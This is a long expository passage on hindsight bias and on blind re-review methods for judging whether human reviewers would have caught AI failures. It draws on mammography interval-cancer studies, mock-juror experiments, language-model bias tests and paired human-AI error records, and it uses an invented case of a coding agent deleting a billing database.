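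Even these experiments leave out part of an investigator's advantage, because participants knew which picture to look at. The engineer had about sixty commands to get through, and a radiologist has hundreds of images in a single CT study, while the investigator starts with the right one. Commands are also text, so the blurred faces are only an analogy. But knowing the outcome affects reading too, since someone who knows about the invoices reads the database's name differently.

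### What reduces the bias

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply and the least effective. Fischhoff told participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome, which cut the average increase from 10.8 points to 9.2, a reduction too small to distinguish from chance. Harley and colleagues told participants about the visual bias and asked them to avoid it, also without success. In a legal setting tested by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), three quarters of the people who considered a flood in advance thought it too unlikely to justify further precautions by a city. Most of those who judged after a flood called the city's decision not to take those precautions negligent, and an instruction designed to counter hindsight made no significant difference.

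Considering the opposite works somewhat better. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was correct and then stated what probability they would have given it. Others did the same, but first wrote down one reason why each of the three diagnoses might have been right. Fewer people in the second group showed the bias. The reported test statistic implies a correlation of only about 0.17 between listing reasons and avoiding the bias, so the paper's title, *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, overstates the effect.

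The number of reasons also matters. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more biased, apparently because they took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that the event had been inevitable. An investigator of the lost invoices might therefore write down only two or three good reasons for approving the command, such as the name of the database and the engineer's request to clear out test data. However, Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis found no significant reduction in hindsight bias across the studies that tried to reduce it.

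In the experiments with blurred photographs, evaluators were less biased when their eye movements resembled those of the original viewers, and showing evaluators where the original viewers had looked reduced the bias. Few investigators have a recording of a reviewer's gaze. Replaying the session at its original speed, with all sixty commands in order, might also reduce the bias somewhat, but these experiments did not test that.

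Another remedy is to have people write down an estimate before they learn the outcome, so that the outcome cannot influence it. Learning the outcome can still distort their memory of the estimate, as the study of Nixon's trips showed, and a team that revises its estimates after discussing the outcome loses the benefit. In practice, someone has to prepare the case for colleagues who do not yet know the outcome.

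Withholding the outcome altogether removes its influence by definition, because experimenters measure the bias against the judgments of people who do not know the outcome. But this is difficult to do properly. Reviewers of a real case may guess that something went wrong, and a case description can reveal the answer even after the answer is deleted. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) found the second problem in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, where they gave four language models different accounts of the same emergency admissions and asked for a diagnosis. The models were right 25.4% of the time when given information recorded at or before arrival, 39.7% when given summaries of the kind that benchmarks use, which a model had written from the later records, and 45.3% when given the histories in discharge notes.

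Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered all the scores but left the gaps as large as before. The later texts still contained symptom words that pointed to the diagnosis, such as "melena" (black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut), and their writers may have selected those details because they knew the diagnosis. Hindsight may not explain the whole gap, because the arrival records lacked the history that a doctor would have taken at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. For the invented case, the raw session log is safer than an incident report with its last line deleted, because someone writing a timeline after the loss will already dwell on the database and pass over the fifty-odd harmless commands before it.

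### Mock jurors and the AI's flag

If an AI also reviewed the case, people judging the human reviewer afterwards may know its verdict too. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, mock jurors considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the scan, 56% if no AI was used, and 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed.

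AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always overruled it. The bleed, the flag and the injury were the same whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. When the radiologist read it once, with the AI's flag in view, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did, close to the level with no AI.

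Jurors have some reason to treat a flag as a sign that the bleed was visible, since the AI's result is some evidence of how hard the scan was to read. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the AI flags healthy scans and how closely its errors track those of radiologists. It doesn't depend on whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice, yet that moved the jurors' verdict by 22 points. The difference may reflect a view about diligence, which jurors can fairly weigh but which is little evidence of whether another radiologist would have found the bleed. Participants in every version knew about the brain damage, so these experiments cannot show how much of the blame came from hindsight.

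### Language models as investigators

A company might use a language model to judge whether a reviewer would have caught a failure, because a model can read a long session log in seconds. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some models.

Newer models can show the reverse of the human bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible sequels. Models estimated how likely a sequel was, either in advance or after being told that it had happened and instructed to set that knowledge aside. The main test covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all four configurations, the average estimate was slightly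 lower after the fact than in advance, by 1.9 and 4.0 points for the two Gemini settings, as if the models had overcorrected.

The result depended on wording. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 points. When the higher Gemini setting gave five weighted estimates instead of one, its 4-point underestimate became an overestimate of half a point. The situations were also public, so they may have been in the models' training data. No model had to judge a failure or predict what a reviewer would have noticed. Jhang also cites work by Matsuura and colleagues (2026) in which knowing the outcome did shift models' judgments of clinical timelines, as hindsight bias would predict.

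Other tests give stronger reasons not to rely on telling a model to forget the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to forecast events while pretending not to know the results, which they had learned in training. Over 477 questions, there was still a 52% gap in performance between pretended and real ignorance. Models built for reasoning imitated ignorance less faithfully, even though their written reasoning looked better. So even if a model's explanation never mentions the outcome, an investigator cannot conclude that the model ignored it.

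Knowing the answer also helps a model choose evidence. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) compared how models gathered clinical evidence with and without knowledge of the diagnosis. Over the first three requests, the probability they gave to the correct diagnosis rose by 0.30 with that knowledge and by 0.08 without it. The averages are more reliable than any single case, because the models' leading diagnosis often changed even when the evidence was identical. A human investigator can make a similar mistake by picking out three log entries and asking whether the engineer would have refused after reading them, because the engineer would have had to know which three to read.

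Models have one advantage over people because they can put a question to a fresh copy of themselves that does not know the outcome. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with race and gender rather than outcomes. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, made decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Telling the models to decide as if they did not know the person's race and gender moved their answers further from the ones they gave when that information was absent. The average distance, in log-odds, grew from 1.34 to 5.46 for Qwen and from 3.85 to 9.24 for GPT-4.1. Christian and Mazor then let the models put the question to a new copy that had never seen the information. When writing to the copy, the models usually left out explicit mentions of race and gender but often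 left in gendered pronouns.

An investigator could do the same with the log of the coding session by cutting it off just before the deletion and asking a fresh copy of the model whether to approve the next command. The copy would have no information about the invoices unless the incident was in its training data. However, its answer would show what the model would have decided, which may differ from what the engineer would have decided.

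## Blind re-review of cases that went wrong

In a blind review, reviewers who don't know how a case ended look at the same material the original reviewer had and record what they would do. The share who would have stopped the failure is an estimate of the catch probability. The best-studied cases are interval cancers, which are breast cancers found between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

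Interval breast cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, report 8 to 21 per 10,000 screenings in most programmes that screen every two years. When one appears, many programmes have radiologists re-examine the earlier mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and judge whether the cancer was visible. They have the same image that the first reader passed, the later diagnosis shows where the cancer was, and years of routine review have built up hundreds of cases. Someone investigating a single AI failure, such as a deleted database, may have the original material and know what went wrong, but has no such collection of cases.

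In most of the studies that Houssami and Hunter collected, radiologists classed 20–25% of interval cancers as missed. Most of the others were invisible on the earlier film even in hindsight, so no reader could have caught them. But the original readers were people, and the films they passed are likely to be ones that people find hard, so these percentages can't be used to estimate the share of an AI's misses that a human would catch. How much the percentage changes with the method of review does carry over to AI.

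### One set of cancers, six answers

Hofvind, Skaane and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers*, measured that movement directly. Six radiologists with 9 to 34 years' experience read mammograms from the Norwegian screening programme, covering 231 interval cancers, 117 cancers detected by screening and 373 normal cases. They scored them on a five-point scale on which 2 meant "probably benign" and 4 "probably malignant". The study used four review designs, two blinded and two in which the radiologists were informed. It also counted misses in two further ways, based on the radiologists' scores.

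| Review design or counting rule | Interval cancers classed as missed | Share of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded, individual | 46 | 20% |
| Blinded, in pairs | 54 | 23% |
| Informed, individual | 83 | 36% |
| Informed, by consensus | 78 | 34% |
| At least four radiologists gave a score of 2 or more | 39 | 17% |
| As above, but with a score of 4 or more | 3 | 1% |

When radiologists reviewed the cases individually, having information raised the number of cancers they counted as missed by the original readers from 46 to 83. At least 37 cancers therefore counted as missed in the informed review but not in the blinded one. *Previous mammograms in patients with impalpable breast-carcinoma* (Harvey, 1993) had already compared blinded and retrospective readings of 152 earlier mammograms from patients whose cancers could not be felt. The Norwegian figures also show the effect of changing only the threshold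 while keeping the same readers.

That effect was much larger. Raising the required score from "probably benign" to "probably malignant" cut the count from 39 to 3, so the full range was 1.3% to 35.9%. A score of 2 means that the reader noticed something. Whether it would have led to a catch depends on what the programme does with a 2. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024) re-reviewed cases from a later Norwegian trial, in which a 2 from either of two readers sent the case to a meeting that decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. In a programme that recalled women only for probable cancers, the same 2 would have changed nothing. An engineer who thinks "odd name for a test database" but still approves the deletion has done the equivalent of giving a 2.

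### Comparison cases and hidden insertion

The number of cancers reviewers find also depends on which other films are in the set. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) summarises an experiment in which Moberg and colleagues mixed the earlier films of 59 women with interval cancers into 416 others, nearly all normal, so about one film in eight came from a woman with an interval cancer. Three reviewers marked the film as suspicious and correctly identified where the cancer later appeared for 15%, 15% and 12% of the interval cancers. When the set contained only interval cancers, the figures were 27%, 27% and 25%.

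A reviewer who knows that every film comes from a woman with cancer has good reason to keep looking until they find something. Including normal films gives the reviewer a reason to hold back, because they could now raise a false alarm. But even one cancer case in eight is far more than in ordinary screening, where an interval cancer follows roughly one screening in 500 to 1,200 at the rates Houssami and Hunter report.

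Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, came closer to normal conditions by hiding old films in radiologists' daily work. They changed the identifiers so that the films looked current, and they added no more than one interval cancer to a day's reading. Three experienced radiologists read the films without knowing that a review was under way. The same 21 cancers had already been through the centre's standard review. Radiologists in that review knew they were taking part in one, and they read 17 to 20 interval cancers with every 80 normal films. The hidden review classed 3 of the 21 cancers as missed, compared with 6 in the standard review.

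Neither group knew which films came from women with cancer, so the comparison tests only the effect of knowing that a review was taking place. A gap of three cancers could easily be due to chance. The pilot is better evidence that hidden insertion is practical, at least in small numbers, than that it halves the share of misses.

### Right alarm, wrong place

A reviewer can flag the right case for the wrong reason. In Moberg's mixed reading, two of the three reviewers flagged almost as many interval cancers for the wrong reason as for the right one. Counting every flag on those films as a catch would have roughly doubled these two reviewers' scores.

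The same correction matters when the reviewer is an AI. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. It gave 143 of them (33%) its highest risk score. The system is designed to give that score to about a tenth of all screening mammograms, so about 43 of the 429 would have received it even if the score were unrelated to cancer. Radiologists then checked the system's marks on the images. In 83 cases (19%), the system had correctly marked a sign of cancer that was visible in retrospect.

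Even a correct alarm may not prevent the failure. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had three radiologists re-read mammograms from 119 interval cancers in a Swiss screening programme, mixed with 90 normal ones. The radiologists classed 37 of the cancers as potentially missed. But the original readers had sent 23 of those 37 to a consensus meeting, and 15 of the women had undergone further tests, sometimes including a biopsy, without anyone finding cancer. Another reader raising the same alarm might not have changed the outcome for those 15. The study also lacked the mammograms taken at diagnosis, so it is hard to confirm that the radiologists had suspected the spot where the cancer appeared.

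### False alarms beside catches

A reviewer who objects to everything will catch every failure, so a catch rate means little without the rate of objections to harmless cases. In *Interval breast cancers in screening*, Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues (2007) gave six radiologists 20 films from women with interval cancers and 80 from women without. Reading blind, the radiologists classed an average of 24% of the interval cancers as screening errors. They also classed 19% of the normal films as errors.

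A standard correction for guessing shows how little remains. If *c* is the share of failures that reviewers flag and *f* the share of harmless cases they flag, then:

corrected catch rate = (*c* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

With 24% and 19%, the result is about 6%. The formula assumes that a reviewer either recognises a failure or flags it as often as a harmless case. This is crude, because a reviewer may also have a vague suspicion that something is wrong. The formula still helps distinguish a reviewer who recognises failures from one who is suspicious in general.

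Moshina and colleagues reported starker results. They had five radiologists read 239 examinations blind, and counted a film as flagged if at least two of the five gave it a score of 2 or more. The radiologists flagged 2 of 19 films from women with interval cancers and 39 of 91 from women whose cancers were detected at the next screening. They also flagged 43 of the 90 normal films, a higher rate than in either cancer group. Without the normal films for comparison, the 39 flagged films would have looked like solid evidence of missed cancers.

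In the informed review that followed, the five radiologists worked together and applied a stricter standard, which required an obvious finding at the site of the cancer. They classed 1 of the 19 and 17 of the 91 as missed, fewer than in the blinded review. Knowing the outcome inflates the count of missed cancers when other things are equal, but a low enough threshold can inflate a blinded count by more.

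The false alarm rate also shows whether reviewers are behaving as they do at work. The three reviewers in Moberg's mixed reading wanted to recall 3%, 8% and 11% of the normal cases. Lång and colleagues give a recall rate of about 3% for Swedish screening about two decades later. If 3% was also typical in Moberg's time, two of those reviewers were much readier to recall patients than a working radiologist. If reviewers give graded scores, an investigator can afterwards set the threshold at the level where they flag as many harmless cases as they do in ordinary work, and count only the catches above it.

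### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers who see the same films under the same conditions reach very different totals. In the blinded stage of Ciatto and colleagues' study, the number of interval cancers that each radiologist classed as errors ranged from 2 to 8 out of 20. Agreement was slight, with a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the intermediate category of "minimal signs", kappa was 0.06. Among Moshina and colleagues' five radiologists, one gave a score of 2 or more to 16 of the 91 films that preceded a cancer at the next screening, and another did so for 45. A single expert's opinion on whether "a radiologist" would have caught something may therefore depend mainly on which expert the investigator chose.

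Using several reviewers lets us measure how much they disagree. Reviewers often find that a cancer was visible in retrospect. According to AuntMinnie's *Misses on mammo range from typical to nonspecific findings*, an expert who compared earlier and later mammograms judged 286 of 493 cancers visible on the earlier one. Lekanidi, Dilks and colleagues (2013), in *Review of Interval Cancers in a Mammographic Screening Programme*, took 111 interval cancers that an earlier review had judged at least minimally visible and showed the films to three radiologists without telling them where the cancer was. All three found the abnormality in 33% of cases, two in about 28%, one in 22% and none in 17%.

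On average, each radiologist found about 59% of the abnormalities. But the average doesn't distinguish cancers that every radiologist saw from those that none saw, and an investigator needs to know which kind the case involved. Three readers can sort cases only roughly, because if each has a 50% chance of seeing a particular cancer, all three will still see it one time in eight.

Reviewers also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in an abstract for the British Society of Breast Radiology's annual meeting, compared 85 verdicts that nine readers gave at a review of interval cancers with the verdicts the same readers had given at the original screening. In 53 cases the reader had originally passed the film but now wanted to recall the woman, and in the other 32 the reader passed it again. The abstract counted only cancers that the review had judged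 visible, which inflates the share of reversals. Even so, 53 reversals are a strong reason not to settle the invoice case by showing the engineer her old screen and asking what she would have done.

British screening rules allow for both hindsight and disagreement. *Interval cancers and duty of candour* describes a classification, in use since 2017, that counts cases with signs seen only in hindsight as satisfactory screening with learning points. *When are interval cancers notifiable safety incidents* reports a rule of thumb that a case is notifiable if most radiologists would have recalled the woman. This means a catch probability above one half, which is the same as the courts' standard of "more probable than not".

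### Thirty-one radiologists and a lawsuit

In *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) applied blind review to a single disputed case. A patient had a CT scan after major trauma, and four expert witnesses for the plaintiff later identified three findings that the original radiologist had not described. One of these findings was the basis of a lawsuit that has since been settled. The researchers placed the scan among five others, chosen to make the set resemble an ordinary emergency caseload, and sent all six to 31 radiologists who did not know about the outcome or the lawsuit.

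None of the 31 radiologists reported the fracture of the third thoracic vertebra or a one-millimetre widening of the joints at the tenth, but 19 (61%) reported the fracture of the tenth vertebra. HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions* adds that 30 of them found everything in the other trauma scan, which had not led to a lawsuit, so they were not careless in general.

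Semelka and colleagues conclude that the 31 reviewers did not confirm the experts' interpretation. That is right for the interpretation as a whole, but not for every finding. None of the reviewers reported two of the findings, so the probability that a radiologist would catch each one is very probably below about 10%, and the experts were wrong to expect a competent radiologist to report them. Nineteen reviewers reported the fracture, so the best estimate is that a radiologist would probably have caught it. But the 95% confidence interval for that probability runs from about 44% to 76%, so 31 reviewers are too few to establish whether it exceeds one half.

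### Revealing the case in steps

Blind reviewers sometimes lack information that the original reviewer had, and investigators may also want to know what someone could have seen with more information. Stepwise disclosure addresses both issues. Reviewers give a verdict based on limited information, then receive more and give a second verdict without changing the first.

Ciatto and colleagues' six radiologists went through three such stages, two weeks apart. They first read the mixed films blind. Next they learned which films came from women with interval cancers, but not where the cancers were. Finally they saw the mammograms taken at diagnosis. The average share of interval cancers they classed as errors rose from 24% to 33% and then to 42%. About half of the increase came from knowing only that there was something to find, so hiding the location of a failure from reviewers is not enough if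 they know that one occurred.

The order in which reviewers see information matters, even when the information is legitimate. University of Washington's *Interpreting mammograms* (1996) describes a study in which ten radiologists read mammograms with different clinical histories. For five cases, the researchers deliberately supplied a false history, and on average four of the ten radiologists changed an earlier diagnosis and one changed a recommendation about a biopsy. The researchers advised radiologists to examine the film and form a preliminary conclusion before reading the history. They still wanted radiologists to have the history because it helps them choose which further images to take. Lång and colleagues' reviewers similarly looked at each screening mammogram before the diagnostic one, although they knew that every woman had developed cancer.

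### Re-reviewing an AI failure

The same design rules apply when a company re-reviews text, such as a chatbot's harmful reply, a faulty code change that an AI reviewer accepted, or the deletion in the agent's log.

| Rule | AI transcripts | Code changes | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison cases | Harmless conversations on similar subjects | Sound changes to similar code | Sessions with similar commands that did no harm |
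| Realistic ratio | Mostly routine conversations | Mostly sound changes, in a normal day's quantity | Whole sessions, at working speed |
| Correct location | Reviewer marks the harmful reply and explains the harm | Comment identifies the actual fault | Reviewer refuses the harmful command for a relevant reason |
| Stepwise disclosure | Conversation up to the reply, then background, then the complaint | The change, then test results, then the bug report | The command, then earlier output, then the loss |
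| Several reviewers | People who check such conversations | Engineers familiar with the code | Engineers who approve such commands at work |
| False alarms | Harmless replies flagged | Sound changes blocked | Harmless commands refused |

For the lost invoices, the comparison sessions need to include other deletions, some of them of databases with "old" or "test" in their names. If the harmful deletion were the only one, reviewers could pick it out without understanding the danger. The sessions also have to stop at arbitrary points. If the failed session ended at the deletion while the others ran to completion, reviewers could identify the deletion by its position, and if the failed session continued, later commands might reveal the loss.

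Reviewing a set with a realistic share of failures takes less time here than in radiology. Twenty sessions of sixty commands each, with one fatal command among them, give a ratio of 1 in 1,200. A reviewer who spent four seconds on each command, as the engineer used to, would finish in 80 minutes. Code changes take much longer to read, so a company may have to accept a higher share of failures in the set and rely more heavily on the false alarm rate.

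Agent logs have a complication that X-rays lack, because a reviewer's refusal would have changed what the agent did next. If a reviewer refuses the twelfth command, the remaining 48 might never have appeared in real life. The simplest solution is to tell reviewers that the log will continue as recorded whatever they answer. The review then measures whether they would refuse the deletion when it came up, which covers both noticing and judging. It does not measure whether the refusal would have kept the data safe.

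Showing reviewers the evidence in steps lets one review compare both the judgment alone and the two arrangements as wholes. Reviewers give their first verdict on what the automatic approver saw and their second after the terminal output is added. A third verdict, given after they learn that the session ended badly, helps identify which clues were there but should not count towards the catch probability.

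Suppose ten engineers complete the second step and six refuse the deletion. The estimated catch probability is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%. If they also refused 20% of the harmless deletions, correcting for guessing lowers the estimate to 50%. Their verdicts on routine commands provide a further check. Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, so reviewers who refused a fifth of everything they were shown would be much more suspicious than people are at work.

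The reviewers could come from the same company, as long as they had not heard about the loss. Moberg's team found no evidence that radiologists judged films from their own unit more leniently than outsiders did. McCann cautions that this may not hold elsewhere, because the insiders knew that outsiders were reviewing the films too.

### Limits of blind review

Blinded reviewers don't know the outcome, but they usually know they are in a study, and they may read differently there than at work. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) tested this possibility with radiologists. If extra alertness mainly adds catches, as the Stockholm and hidden-insertion results suggest, blind review overestimates what an ordinary reviewer would have caught. A low catch rate is then more informative than a high one. If most alert reviewers approve the deletion, a tired engineer would very likely have approved it too,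 but she might have let it through even if most of them refuse it.

These studies often have few cases. Ciatto and colleagues had 20 interval cancers, Gordon and colleagues 21, and Moshina and colleagues 19, so one cancer more or less changes each result by about five percentage points. Adding reviewers makes the estimate for each failure more precise but does not increase the number of failures. A hundred engineers could estimate the catch probability for the invoice deletion quite precisely, but their result would not show what share of the approver's other failures were AI-only.

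Some cases are too well known for a blind review. Gordon and colleagues could change the identifiers on their films because the identifiers had no bearing on whether a film showed cancer. In the invented case, colleagues would recognise the name "billing-test-old", but the name is also the clue the engineer might have noticed, so changing it would change the test. The company could recruit outsiders and ask them afterwards whether they had recognised the incident. If the failure made the news, the company might have to write similar cases instead. It would then learn how often people catch failures of that type rather than whether they would have caught this one.

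Standards also change between the failure and the review. Godden and colleagues suggest that greater experience is one reason readers reversed their verdicts. Engineers who have since read about agents destroying data, or whose employers now require a backup before any deletion, may refuse a command that nearly everyone would have approved a year earlier. The company in the invented case can check for this because it has a year of the engineer's verdicts. It can use commands from that year as comparison cases. If the new reviewers refuse many that she approved and that did no harm, they are applying a stricter standard than hers.

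## Records in which humans and AI judged the same cases

Study conditions and changing standards are not a problem if a person already judged the case during ordinary work, before anyone knew the outcome. If an AI judged the same case, and neither saw the other's verdict, the two verdicts form a pair. In a collection of such cases, called a paired record, every failure falls into one of four cells.

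| | Human caught it | Human let it through |
|---|---|---|
| AI caught it | Both right | Human-only error |
| AI let it through | AI-only failure | Both wrong (shared failure) |

The bottom row holds the AI's misses, so an investigator can count them and work out what share a human caught. Nobody has to imagine what a reviewer would have done, a judgment that hindsight could distort. Hindsight can still affect the record if someone has to decide afterwards which cases count as failures, but in cancer screening a biopsy usually settles that.

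### Radiologists and an AI on 864 cancers

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, built a paired record from 114,229 screening mammograms taken at one American centre between 2006 and 2023. Radiologists had read all of them in the normal way and recalled some women for further tests. In 864 cases, breast cancer was diagnosed within 12 months. The researchers later ran the same images through Mirai, an open-source AI model that scores the risk of cancer over the next year.

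They then worked out what would have happened if the centre had used the scores to rule out low-risk mammograms, so that no radiologist read them. With a threshold of 0.20, the AI would have ruled out 85,220 mammograms, or 75% of the total. These included 223 of the cancers.

| | Radiologist recalled the woman | Radiologist did not | Total cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kept the mammogram for a radiologist | 575 | 66 | 641 |
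| AI ruled the mammogram out | 141 | 82 | 223 |
| Total | 716 | 148 | 864 |

Radiologists caught 141 (63%) of the 223 cancers the AI missed, and missed the other 82 (37%). Among all the cancers, they missed 17%. If their misses had been independent of the AI's, they would have missed about 38 of the 223, roughly half as many as they did.

Bernstein and colleagues define three rates, all expressed as a share of the mammograms that the AI rules out:

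- The gross false omission rate counts every cancer among them. Here it is 223 out of 85,220, or 0.26%.
- The net false omission rate counts only the cancers that radiologists had caught, which gives 141 out of 85,220, or 0.17%.
- The adjusted net false omission rate also gives credit for extra cancers that radiologists might find among the mammograms they still read. If they found 30% of the 66 they had missed, the 141 would fall to 121 and the rate to 0.14%.

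All three are tiny because nearly everyone screened is healthy. The useful number for an investigator is the share of the AI's misses that radiologists had caught, which is 63% (the net rate divided by the gross rate).

The adjustment is based on the idea that radiologists may do better when they have fewer mammograms to read and more of them show cancer. Bernstein and colleagues chose 30% as an illustration and say the true figure is unknown. At a threshold of 0.20, the figure makes little difference to the conclusion, because even if radiologists found all 66, the centre would still miss 75 more cancers than before. At a stricter threshold of 0.05, the AI would rule out 49 cancers, 30 of which radiologists had caught, and would keep 129 that they had missed. Finding 30% of those 129 would more than make up for the 30 lost, but finding 10% would leave the centre 17 cancers worse off. These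 totals help in deciding whether to use the AI, but they don't show whether a radiologist would have caught a particular cancer that the AI ruled out.

The overlap between the AI's misses and radiologists' misses also depends on the AI's threshold. Radiologists had missed 39% of the cancers with scores up to 0.05, 37% of those up to 0.20 and 28% of those up to 0.50. Raising the threshold makes the AI miss more cancers that radiologists find easier to catch, so two hospitals using the same AI at different thresholds could find different amounts of overlap.

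### What the counts leave uncertain

The 82 cancers that both humans and AI missed are interval cancers. Many were probably invisible on the earlier film, so missing them was not necessarily an oversight.

The count of 141 catches may be slightly too high, because a recall counts as a catch even if the radiologist was worried about a different spot. Radiologists also recalled 7% of the women without cancer whose mammograms the AI would have ruled out, so they would have recalled a few of the women with cancer by chance. The correction for guessing only lowers the share they caught from 63% to about 61%.

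The radiologists also had more information than the AI. They could use the rest of the clinical data and, for some women, three-dimensional images, while Mirai used only two-dimensional ones. The record therefore compares the radiologists and Mirai along with the information each had, and some of the 141 may reflect better evidence rather than better judgment.

Each of the 864 verdicts also reflects a single decision by one radiologist, and another might have decided differently. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, took 26 cancers on which a commercial AI and earlier human readers had disagreed. The AI had missed 15 that at least one reader had flagged, and had flagged 11 that at least one reader had missed. Fourteen other radiologists then examined all 26 without knowing who had missed what. For the 15 that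 the AI had missed, they saw no lesion in 29% of their readings and judged cancer very likely in only 20%. A cancer can therefore be counted as missed only by the AI because one reader caught it, even if most radiologists would not have.

The cancers that the AI missed were also smaller, with a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that human readers missed. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people tended to overlook cancers, while the AI tended to score them too low, sometimes just under its threshold. The evidence is limited, since 10 of the 11 cancers that human readers missed came from a single hospital's data. Because the study included only cancers on which the AI and human readers disagreed, it cannot show what share of the cancers missed by the AI were also missed by human readers.

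### Brain scans, written cases and fake photographs

Three other records can be used to compare human errors on the cases the AI missed with human errors overall. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) used 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. An on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had read each scan, and a specialist had read it again within a few days. The researchers confirmed bleeding on 176 scans. Aidoc, the best of the three AI systems, missed 17 of them.

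Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. A physician or model missed a case if the correct diagnosis was not on their list of suggestions. The researchers also pooled the lists of five physicians at a time.

*Can You Trust What You See?* compared the majority verdict of lay participants with the majority verdict of four models on real and synthetic legal images. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2% of the images, only the models' majority on 18.8%, and only the participants' majority on 10.4%.

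| Record | Human reviewer | Human error rate on the AI's misses | Human error rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | Radiologist | 37% | 17% |
| Järlevi and colleagues | On-call radiologist | 41% (7 of 17) | 14% |
| Järlevi and colleagues | Specialist, after the first reading | 12% (2 of 17) | 5% |
| Zöller and colleagues | One physician | 62–70% | 49% |
| Zöller and colleagues | Five physicians pooled | 35–45% | 22% |
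| *Can You Trust What You See?* | Majority of lay participants | 45% | 26% |

In every row, people did worse on the cases the AI missed than they did overall, as the covariance formula predicts when the same cases are hard for both. But in all but one row, they got more than half of the AI's misses right. So even when people and AI miss the same cases more often than chance would predict, people may still catch most of the AI's failures. Whether they would catch a failure can also depend on who reviews it. A single physician would probably have missed a diagnosis that one of the models missed, but five physicians together would probably have found it.

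The researchers tend to emphasise the differences between human and AI errors. Järlevi and colleagues write that the two often do not overlap, but the on-call radiologist and Aidoc missed seven of the same bleeds, when about two would be expected if their misses were independent. Zöller and colleagues found that a physician and a model who were both wrong were less likely to name the same wrong diagnosis than two models were. This helps when several diagnosticians vote, because the wrong votes are spread over more diagnoses and are less likely to outnumber the correct ones. But a case in which the physician and the model name different wrong diagnoses still belongs in the shared cell, because both missed the correct one.

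All three records have flaws that affect the counts. Nobody re-read the 3,517 head scans that both radiologists and all three AI systems had called clear, so any bleed that all five missed is absent from the record. Five such bleeds would raise the number of Aidoc's misses that the on-call radiologist also missed from 7 of 17 to 12 of 22, more than half. The mammography record has a milder form of the same problem, because a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed counts only if it was found within a year.

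In Zöller and colleagues' data, each model had to suggest five diagnoses while physicians could stop at one, which probably makes physicians look worse. The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. An editorial board chose the cases partly for their teaching value, so they are not typical of those seen in a clinic.

On the legal images, the models never called a real photograph fake, so all their errors were fakes they accepted. People accepted some fakes too, but they also rejected 36% of the real photographs. Their overall error rate of 26% therefore includes both missed fakes and false alarms, and they must have caught some fakes by guessing. An investigator should count the two kinds of error in separate tables.

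### Auditing before the AI takes over

An organisation can create a paired record on purpose before it hands a task over to AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* describes one such procedure for hospitals, called a paired-error audit. A clinician first records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the AI's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the AI on the same information and scores both answers against a standard chosen in advance. Finally, it counts the cases in which both were right, both were wrong, only the clinician was right, and only the AI was right.

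The AI must not see the clinician's answer either. In a trial the paper cites, a model that answered after the clinician repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When the model answered first, it matched them all in 3%.

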